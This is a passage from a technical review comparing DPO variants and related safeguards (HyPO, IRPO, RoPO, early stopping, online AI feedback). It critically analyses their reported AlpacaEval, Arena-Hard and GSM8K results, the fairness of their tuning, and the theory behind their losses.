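$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \max\{m_{\text{ref}},\, 0\})\big)$$

HyPO would follow the "no reference" columns in this section's first table when the starting lead is −30 and the DPO columns when it is 30. A stronger reference alone would not have the same effect, because even a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly.

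The paper illustrates the problem with a reference lead of −3, a policy lead of −1 and $\beta = 1$, which reduce DPO's factor to 0.12. But its experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.1. At 0.1, the same leads give a factor of 0.45, so the correction matters only for pairs that the reference gets wrong by a wide margin.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
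|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| DPO with a moving reference | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| SimPO | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

HyPO scored highest throughout, but these runs included two other changes. The reference was a model already trained with SimPO, and the loss required an extra lead of 10 on every pair. Without them, HyPO's advantage over DPO, averaged across the two Llama models and both raw and length-corrected win rates, fell from 8.9 to 4.7 points. The correction therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. In a test with identical settings, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time, which is well outside the sampling error for one pair of models.

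Some of HyPO's benefit may come from answer length. HyPO uses total log-probabilities, so it pushes hardest on pairs whose preferred answer is improbable, and those answers will often be long. On Mistral Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate was 16.5 points higher than DPO's, but its length-corrected win rate was only 3.8 points higher. The gains on Llama 3 Instruct didn't show this pattern.

HyPO also lets the policy move further from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference lead of −30, the policy's lead must rise 76 above the reference's to reach a loss of 0.01, compared with 46 under DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky when labels are wrong. If the reference correctly ranks the rejected response higher, DPO's gradient shrinks sooner, while HyPO continues to train the policy towards the wrong label.

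### Estimating a reference from the answers

Jang and colleagues replace the reference with information from the preference pairs themselves. They imagine that one unknown policy, $\pi_w$, wrote all the preferred answers and another, $\pi_l$, wrote all the rejected ones. Their method, Implicit policy Regularized Preference Optimization (IRPO), penalises KL from $\pi_w$ and lowers the reward of answers that $\pi_l$ would often give. Nobody can compute these probabilities, so a discriminator, as in GANPO, learns to estimate the chance $d(x,y)$ that an answer is a preferred one. At its optimum, $d/(1-d)$ equals $\pi_w/\pi_l$, and the loss becomes

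$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta m - \beta \log\!\left[\frac{d(x,y_w)}{1-d(x,y_w)} \cdot \frac{1-d(x,y_l)}{d(x,y_l)}\right]\right)$$

The logarithm replaces $m_{\text{ref}}$. A second version divides every term by the answer's length, as SimPO does. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with two preference datasets for Llama.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct, first dataset | Llama 3 8B Instruct, second dataset | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, Instruct |
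|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.0% | 46.6% | 15.1% | 25.4% |
| ORPO | 27.0% | 35.7% | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| SimPO | 43.5% | 50.7% | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| IRPO | 40.0% | 48.3% | 12.9% | 28.1% |
| IRPO, length-normalised | 41.3% | 52.3% | 17.8% | 28.0% |

Jang and colleagues report gains of up to 15.4 points over methods that need equally little tuning. The 15.4-point gain is in raw win rate over DPO on Mistral Instruct, where the length-corrected gain was 2.7 points. Plain IRPO did worse than DPO on the Mistral base model, and SimPO beat both versions of IRPO in three of the four settings. IRPO's main advantage over SimPO is that it takes less time to tune. Each IRPO run takes 3.7 hours, compared with 1.5 for SimPO, but IRPO has no $\gamma$ to search, so its full set of runs took 11 hours, compared with 27.

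IRPO does not anchor the policy to fluent text in the way that a real reference is meant to. Its objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{Entropy}(\pi)$$

which is the objective for a loss with no reference, plus a bonus for answers more typical of $\pi_w$ than of $\pi_l$. A string that neither policy would ever write can still earn a large bonus if $\pi_l$ is even less likely to write it.

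The discriminator may also contribute little to the loss. If it gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.8 and the rejected one 0.3, the log of the odds ratio is 2.2. In the length-normalised version, with $\beta = 2.5$ and answers of 200 tokens, this gives a target margin of only 0.03. Unless the discriminator is much more confident than this, length-normalised IRPO is close to SimPO with $\gamma = 0$. Jang and colleagues compared IRPO with SimPO at five values of $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.4, but did not include a run at zero, which would have shown whether the discriminator was needed.

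## What helps without changing the loss?

The safeguards described so far mostly change the DPO loss or the reference model inside it. A developer can also keep the standard loss and shorten training, restrict how the weights change, or collect new comparisons on the model's own answers. The evidence is strongest for new comparisons, but their benefit depends on who or what labels them.

### Stopping before the bad optimum

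When a pair has a single label, the DPO loss favours a larger margin until the run ends. In the idealised case where gradient descent acts on the margin itself, the margin $h$ satisfies

$$\beta h + e^{\beta h} - 1 = \beta^2 s$$

where $s$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. At $\beta = 0.1$, a run that ends with a margin of 10 would have ended at 5.8 with half as many steps and at 15.8 with twice as many. Halving or doubling the learning rate would have had the same effect, because only the product matters. Real training is less tidy, because each update also affects other pairs.

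Learning-rate schedules complicate early stopping. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the run, a checkpoint from halfway through has already used 75% of the run's total $s$, so it is more than halfway to the final model.

The clearest evidence on the number of epochs is the Pythia 1B experiment described earlier, in which Huang and colleagues found that DPO's win rate fell steeply between one epoch and four. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small PaLM 2 model on Reddit summaries, and DPO's win rate against the SFT model also dropped sharply, around step 3,500. At their batch size of 128, that is nearly five epochs if they used all of the roughly 92,000 comparisons. By contrast, most of the loosely constrained 6.9B Pythia runs on similar data had peaked after a quarter of an epoch.

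There is less evidence on the learning rate alone. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies on fixed datasets with IPO, using three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two run lengths. They plotted all the results together, which hides the effect of each setting. But the plots include checkpoints from different stages of training, which gives a good idea of what early stopping could achieve with these settings. Even the best of these checkpoints did worse than policies trained on fresh comparisons.

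A single stopping point also can't suit every pair, as Fisch and colleagues point out. The table shows this with the two earlier examples of their bag-of-words policy, both at $\beta = 0.1$ and with the same learning rate. In one example, the answers are "the film was great" and "the film was awful", and in the other they share no words. One unit of training is the time the overlapping pair's preferred answer takes to reach its highest probability.

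| Training time | Preferred answer, overlapping pair | Preferred answer, distinct pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 |
| 3.4 | 0.0006 | 0.0032 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0039 |

Stopping at time 1 is best for the overlapping pair but leaves the distinct pair's preferred answer at a third of the probability it could reach. By time 3.4 the distinct pair has made most of its gains, but the overlapping pair's preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. At time 1 the loss is 0.63 on the overlapping pair and 0.49 on the distinct one, so judging by the loss, the overlapping pair seems to need more training just as its preferred answer begins to lose probability. Filtering out the most similar pairs before training, as described earlier, should make it easier to choose one stopping time that suits the remaining pairs.

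### Restricting the weights

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but allow only certain changes to the network. They start from a measure called hyperspherical energy. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weight vectors of the neurons in a layer, and $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length one, the energy is

$$\mathrm{HE} = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{\|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|}$$

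The energy is low when the neurons point in well-separated directions and high when their directions are close together. Two neurons at right angles have an energy of 1.4, and two at 30 degrees have an energy of 3.9. Earlier work on image models had suggested that these angles encode some of what a network has learned.

Yang and colleagues measured the energy before and after DPO. It rose in the middle and upper layers, fluctuated in the lower ones, and generally changed more when $\beta$ was smaller. They interpret this as a link between energy and overfitting. But a smaller $\beta$ usually lets the whole policy move further, so most measures of weight change would probably show the same pattern.

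Yang and colleagues' method, weight-Rotated Preference Optimization (RoPO), keeps the energy exactly constant. It rotates all the neurons in a layer together, which preserves the angles between them, and can also stretch each neuron. It builds the rotation from four sparse matrices, each of which turns pairs of coordinates. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 12,300 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. The researchers apply RoPO only to the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so it trains 0.0086% of the model's parameters.

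They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2. To correct for length, they multiplied each win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's average answer length to the model's. Multiplying the scores by the reported lengths undoes this correction, and the table includes the resulting plain win rates relative to DPO's.

| Method | Mistral, score | Mistral, plain win rate (DPO = 100) | Llama, score | Llama, plain win rate (DPO = 100) |
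|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 10.2 | 100 | 10.8 | 100 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 9.3 | 81 | 8.0 | 65 |
| IPO | 8.8 | 64 | 8.4 | 72 |
| DPO with length penalty | 9.9 | 92 | 11.1 | 102 |
| DPO with low-rank adapters | 10.0 | 72 | 10.0 | 82 |
| RoPO | 13.0 | 99 | 11.4 | 98 |

RoPO had the best scores, but its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 came entirely from shorter answers. The same was true on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with Mistral, but with Llama, RoPO's plain win rates on those two benchmarks were almost a fifth higher than DPO's. Matching DPO's win rate with shorter answers is still an improvement if DPO's extra text is padding. The abstract gives a lead of up to 10 points on MT-Bench, but the full results show leads of 8.1 and 5.3 points, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

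It is also doubtful that constant energy explains the gains. Yang and colleagues removed half of the rotation matrices in one test and the stretching in another. The energy stayed constant in both, but scores fell by an average of 6.8 and 5.4 points respectively. A version that let the angles between neurons change lost only 2.5 points. Having enough freedom to learn the task seems to have mattered more than preserving the angles.

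RoPO restricts the kind of change but not its size, since a rotation can be large. It also does not bound margins or constrain answers outside the dataset. Training lasted one epoch, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether RoPO protects a model in longer runs.

Low-rank adapters have a similar limitation. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, which limits the number of directions in which the weights can change but not how far they can move. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adapters of rank 16 produced shorter answers than full DPO but had lower plain win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, the length-weighted score rose from 14.8 to 17.7 for Mistral and fell from 20.9 to 13.4 for Llama. Barla and colleagues also trained only adapters in the UltraFeedback runs described earlier, and DPO still over-optimised after several epochs.

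Yang and colleagues also tested for forgetting. They first trained Llama on eight sets of commonsense questions, after which it averaged 85.0% on them. After preference training, it averaged 83.8% with DPO, 85.0% with adapters and 85.4% with RoPO. These differences are small, and IPO scored 85.1% even though it updated all the weights. The result is also hard to interpret because the SFT model from which preference training supposedly started scored only 57.9%.

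Developers can also average the trained weights with the starting weights. For small weight changes, an equal average roughly halves every log-ratio, apart from a constant for each prompt. By the formula for the optimal policy, this is like doubling $\beta$ after training while keeping the same implicit reward. They could therefore try several strengths of regularisation without retraining. Yang and colleagues did not test averaging, and in theory it can only shrink a bad change. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and training changes them to 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. Halving the log-ratios gives 0.37, 0.12 and 0.52, so the unjudged third answer would still be the most likely.

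### Comparing the model's own answers

Collecting new comparisons between the policy's own answers addresses this problem directly. If a policy starts to give an unjudged answer 10% of the time, 18% of the pairs it generates for that prompt will compare that answer with a different one. If the answer is worse, it will usually lose, and the next DPO step will lower its probability relative to the other answer. The sampled KL penalty described earlier also covers the policy's own answers, but it doesn't depend on their quality.

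New comparisons sampled from the policy don't give the margin a finite target. If a labeller always prefers A to B, training on those comparisons keeps widening the margin between them. But as the policy generates B less often, such comparisons nearly stop, so training does little to push down answers the model already rarely gives. Likelihood displacement can still occur, as it did when Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of refusals that the models themselves had generated.

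Guo and colleagues use a method they call online AI feedback. At each training step, the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a larger model (PaLM 2-L) chooses the better one, and the policy is updated with the ordinary DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. PaLM 2-L compares the answers in both orders to reduce position bias. On Reddit summaries, offline DPO (training on the fixed human-labelled dataset) performed better at first. Online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 steps and was still improving when offline DPO's performance had declined.

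They then chose the best online and offline models and had people compare the answers:

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

The percentages match whole-number counts out of 54 to 99 comparisons, so the samples were probably small, but the leads are too large to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues selected the best offline DPO models, so early stopping would not have closed the gap.

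However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. The online policy learned from a large model's labels, while the offline policy learned from human labels. The online policy also received new pairs at every step instead of repeating old ones. In a four-way comparison of summaries, people preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7% and RLHF 6%. RLHF also trains on the policy's own answers, but its reward model learned from a fixed dataset. A strong labeller may therefore account for much of the gain.

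### Is coverage the whole explanation?

Tang and colleagues controlled for the source of the labels. They relabelled four preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model and trained the offline policy directly on these labels with IPO. For the online policy, they trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same labels and used it to judge the policy's new answers. Both policies were the same size as the preference model. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally had a higher win rate. Its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, although the difference was small on two of them. Training on new answers therefore helped without any additional information from the gold model.

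They then tested whether better coverage explained the gap. They saved all the comparisons from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The comparisons would have reproduced the online run in their original order, and shuffling them only lightly did no harm. With more shuffling, they gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where they closed most of the gap.

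Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can't explain the advantage of online training. That is true if coverage means only the set of answers in the data. But the saved data cover the answers the online policy gave as it trained, and a policy that learns from them in a different order may drift to answers outside the data. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. SFT keeps a policy near the saved answers, whereas the IPO loss allows it to move away.

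Better answers didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated both answers in each pair with a fully trained online policy and had the gold model label them. The offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the SFT model, although the answers in its dataset were far better. Pairs in which the SFT model had written one of the answers worked better. This suggests that answers close to what the model already writes are more useful than better answers from elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland's account of why DPO does better on a model's own answers agrees with this.

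Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. These were T5 models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

### When the labeller is wrong

Later work has tried to get more information from the labeller. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has an AI model score each new answer instead of choosing between two. They found that these scores agreed with human judgements more than AI preferences did, and report better results than online AI feedback and online RLHF. Their method also replaces the preference loss with SFT weighted by the scores, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

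Generating and labelling new answers takes time, and several rounds may be necessary before results improve. In the Pythia 2.8B experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used an explicit preference model to rank several new answers in each round, then trained iterative DPO on the best and the worst. They attribute part of iterative DPO's advantage to this preference model. Training took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with the labels intact and with 30% or 45% of them flipped before the preference model learned from them.

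| Training | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 53.4% | 24.4% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 57.6% | 18.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% |

Iterative DPO needed three rounds to beat offline DPO with the original labels. When 45% of the labels were flipped, it made the model much worse in the first round and worse still in the next two, while offline DPO did little harm. A labeller that guessed at random would not push the policy in any consistent direction. The 24.4% win rate after one round therefore suggests that the preference model had learned consistent errors, which later rounds reinforced. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers may have made this worse, because the most extreme scores often have the largest errors.

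A labeller that starts out accurate can become less reliable as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model agreed less and less with the gold model as the online policy moved away from the original data. They suggest that this partly explains why online training also eventually over-optimised. Updating the preference model with human labels on the policy's recent answers could slow this decline, but would make training more expensive. A cheaper precaution is to evaluate the policy with a judge that did not label its training data. Guo and colleagues trained policies on PaLM 2's labels and evaluated them with Gemini Pro and human raters.

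## Which safeguards hold up under equal tuning, and which do published recipes use?

When researchers tune DPO as carefully as competing methods, most of those methods' leads shrink to within sampling error, at least in runs of one epoch. A finite target for the margin helps more clearly when training continues until DPO's margins become very large. Published settings are weak evidence on either point, because many come from earlier recipes and can fail on a new model or dataset.

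### How unequal tuning creates a gain

In the earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues, χPO led DPO by 36 points after one epoch at $\beta = 0.005$ but had no clear lead at $\beta = 0.05$. Testing only the smaller value would have made χPO look far better than DPO, even though DPO at the larger value beat χPO at the smaller one.

The learning rate matters as well. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO at many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst runs differed by 295 Elo points, so the best model should win 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points. If that is the gain of the best run, the worst run ended 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it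 two times in three. A new method that left the SFT model unchanged would then look like a clear improvement on badly tuned DPO.

A fair test also tries the same number of settings for each method. Jang and colleagues searched 18 settings for SimPO and three for DPO. Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting, and the benchmark has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 18 settings will score about 2.7 points too high on average, and the best of three about 1.3 points too high. Using the same prompts for every setting makes the errors partly shared, which reduces this bias. Choosing settings on separate prompts removes it from the final scores. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose its DPO settings and checkpoints this way, using win rates on held-out UltraFeedback prompts rather than AlpacaEval test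 scores.

Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO using a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $\beta = 0.01$ for both, and called the comparison fair. It isolates the effect of changing the loss at that one setting. But HyPO is less constrained than DPO at the same $\beta$, as explained earlier, so DPO with a smaller $\beta$ might have done as well. Testing this would require training both methods at several values of $\beta$ and comparing their quality at equal KL.

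Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO's preference term and with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, ORPO had the higher length-corrected win rate (24.1% against 23.4%), while DPO had the higher raw win rate (20.0% against 17.8%). Neither difference is large compared with the sampling error, but reporting only one score would hide the reversal.

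Repeated training runs are necessary because the random seed alone can move a score by several points. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO under two seeds and got 16.5% and 12.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Many papers still train each method once. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), every comparison in the appendix on sensitivity to settings uses the same seed. The paper acknowledges that its confidence intervals treat the trained models as fixed and don't correct for the choice of settings. The strongest variant in its main table beat a DPO model 64.7% of the time, but it combined length normalisation with a refitted scale, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

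A test needs to cover skills outside the preference data. With $\beta = 0.01$, Mahadik and colleagues got the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's best chat scores at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, but its best average on seven fixed benchmarks, such as science questions and mathematics, at $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A method tuned for chat can therefore score lower on other skills than a method tuned for those skills, even if the two loss functions are equally good.

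### Curvature, coverage and a test on summaries

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer IPO's squared loss to DPO's logistic loss. They compare the trained policy $\pi$ with a benchmark policy $\pi^*$, the one that would minimise the loss on every pair if the true preference probabilities were known. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the trained policy's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's. If the loss has curvature of at least $c$ around the benchmark, a small excess loss implies a small error in the margins:

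$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(h - h^*)^2\big] \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{c}$$

The next step needs coverage. Let $e(x,y)$ be the trained policy's error in an answer's log-probability, measured relative to the average error on the dataset's answers to that prompt. The theorem assumes a constant $C$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[e(x,y)^2\big] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[e(x,y)^2\big]$$

for every policy the network can represent, with both sides averaged over prompts. The distance $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ is then at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon/c}$ when the excess loss is small, ignoring constants.

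If the benchmark sometimes gives an answer that the dataset lacks, the data may not constrain that answer's probability, and then no finite $C$ exists. The theorem therefore rules out drift to unjudged answers by assumption, unless the network's shared parameters tie those answers closely to the ones in the dataset. It also assumes that margins stay within a fixed range, which DPO doesn't enforce.

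As a function of $\beta h$, the squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, whereas the logistic loss has a curvature of $\sigma(\beta h)\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is 0.25 at the start of training but only 0.007 at $\beta h = 5$. Once DPO's margins are large, very different margins produce almost the same loss, so a low loss is a poor measure of how close the policy is to the benchmark.

Each loss has its own benchmark, so the theorem doesn't prove that the squared loss gives better answers. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the squared loss is minimised at $\beta h = 0.6$ and the logistic loss at 1.39. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model that fits the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. The reference model determines which policy is the benchmark but doesn't appear in the bound. Using the SFT model as the reference gives a more desirable benchmark.

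They tested both choices on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, training it with each loss, both with and without the reference. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the SFT model. All four versions improved at a similar rate at first. Those with the logistic loss peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while those with the squared loss stayed near their peak. By the end, the average margin was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate the curvature at 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO.

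The theory predicts the collapse under DPO, but the experiment doesn't isolate curvature. The researchers tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest, so an even lower value might have given a higher peak. For IPO they report $\beta = 0.5$, which sets a target margin of only 2. IPO's policy was therefore much more tightly constrained, and the two methods were not compared at equal KL. Stopping DPO at its peak would also have avoided the collapse.

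Removing the reference had a smaller effect. The small, consistent loss of quality that the paper reports occurred only with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, the versions with and without the reference did about equally well against the SFT model. When judges compared the two directly, they slightly preferred the version without the reference early on and strongly preferred DPO after about 5,000 steps, but both had collapsed by then.

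### Eight losses with a tuned β

Gorbatovski and colleagues, from the group that proposed updating the reference during training, ran a much larger comparison. They trained two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B with eight losses, tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each, and usually tested three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning that they depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and score each answer separately. Cal-DPO, for example, adds a target for each log-ratio to the logistic loss:

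$$-\log\sigma(h) + \Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

A policy can't achieve a low Cal-DPO loss by making both answers less likely, so the loss directly counteracts likelihood displacement. The other pointwise losses are Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), APO-Zero and Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT).

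The table gives each method's win rate at its best setting. For summarisation, GPT-4o compared 500 of each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The Arena-Hard scores come from models trained on UltraFeedback. The values of $\beta$ aren't comparable across methods, because each loss uses $\beta$ differently.

| Method | Type | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Best $\beta$, Llama 3.1 8B |
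|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | – |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 1.0 |
| ORPO, preference term only | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 0.003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT, preference term only | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 0.1 |

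On summaries, seven of the eight methods score within 2.4 points of each other, and a win rate near 91% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about 2 points either way, so even SimPO's lead over DPO could be due to chance. Neither using IPO's finite target nor removing the reference model made a clear difference.

The pairwise methods beat the pointwise ones on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. If the methods were ranked at random, pairwise methods would take all four top places on a benchmark one time in 70, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.014. Unequal tuning can't easily explain the gap, because the pointwise methods had at least as many settings to choose from as DPO and IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve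 the ranking. Controlling each answer's probability separately lowered chat quality here, and the study doesn't show whether it preserved other skills.

Tuning $\beta$ had a far larger effect than most of the differences in the table. ASFT originally had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points. At $\beta = 1$, it would have scored about 44%, compared with DPO's 91%.

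The study also tested ORPO's SFT term. Llama 3.1 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained in the original way, with the SFT and preference terms together from the base model. Running SFT first and then using only the preference term raised this to 24.1%, but keeping the SFT term in the second stage gave 13.4%. This is evidence against a heavy SFT term for chat, but not against the much lighter ones discussed earlier. The best weight for the preference term in the one-stage runs was the largest one tried, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap.

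A reference model seemed to help when there was little SFT data. With 1% to 5% of the usual SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the methods without a reference model, with some exceptions. With 10%, every method reached about 95% of the score it got with all the data.

### Why the two studies disagree

Agarwal and colleagues found a large advantage for the squared loss, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found none. The chosen values of $\beta$ explain much of this difference. In the larger study's notation, IPO's target margin is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 500 at the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin upward at a given margin size, as a share of its initial push. A negative value means the loss pushes the margin down.

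| Study and loss | $h = 2$ | $h = 20$ | $h = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, squared, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0% | −900% | −4,900% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, logistic, $\beta = 0.1$ | 90% | 24% | 0.01% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO, $\beta = 0.001$ | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO, $\beta = 0.003$ | 100% | 97% | 85% |

At the settings in the last two rows, the IPO and DPO losses are almost the same until margins become very large. Tuning for chat quality had raised IPO's target margin so much that it hardly restrained the policy. In the smaller study, however, the squared loss stopped the margin from growing almost immediately.

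Training time matters too. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch, or about 480 updates on UltraFeedback. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, DPO's average margin was 73 at $\beta = 0.1$. A pair with that margin has a loss of only 0.0007, so the policy had almost completely fitted its labels. The two results are compatible if a tight finite target protects a policy that trains for too long but adds little to a short, well-tuned run.

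### Twenty variants at fixed settings

Li compared 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, preference pairs generated by the model itself, and five runs per variant. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changing the loss function is worth about one percentage point.

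The data don't support such a precise conclusion. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If another method's scores varied as much, it would need to lead DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. ORPO led by 4.1 points and DPO-Positive by 3.9, and neither passed. Those were the two highest scores, and both methods protect the probability of preferred answers, which agrees with the benefit Pang and colleagues found on mathematics. IPO led DPO by 2.6 points, label smoothing led it by 1.0, and the hinge loss led it by 0.1.

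The runs were also less independent than they appear. A software bug stopped the random seed from changing the order of the data, so 12 of the 20 variants finished with identical losses in all five runs. It is unclear why their accuracies still varied. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO scored 52.2%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, the same order as before.

None of the variants was tuned separately. SimPO ran at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ of 5, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues give the recommended ratio as 0.5. At a ratio of 5, a pair's gradient weight in SimPO stays above half its maximum until the preferred answer's tokens are on average 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's. This may have contributed to SimPO's poor result, but it can't fully explain it, because SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters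 with the same settings. It scored 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 81.4% for IPO.

The choice of method hardly mattered on tasks outside the training data. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by only 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems, and no method moved the average on three general benchmarks by more than 0.3 points. These results are reassuring about short runs on narrow data, but training lasted only three epochs of 400 small batches each, so they provide little evidence about the loss of skills in longer runs on chat data.

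### Tested settings and inherited ones

Developers usually publish the settings that worked for one model, dataset and starting checkpoint, and others then reuse them. Mahadik and colleagues make this point about several open recipes, including those for Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and add that developers often chose the settings using a fixed set of capability benchmarks. Such a recipe shows that a combination of settings can work, but it shows that a particular safeguard was necessary only if the developer also trained the model without it.

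The next table separates settings that researchers tested from those they took over.

| Setting | Where it was used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Direct comparison with HyPO by Yuan and colleagues | Taken from the Zephyr recipe |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | Five Qwen3 sizes on the Olmo project's preference data, by Mahadik and colleagues | Tested, but the lowest value in the range |
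| DPO, $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.01 | Llama 3 and Mistral on UltraFeedback, by Gorbatovski and colleagues | Tested against five other values |
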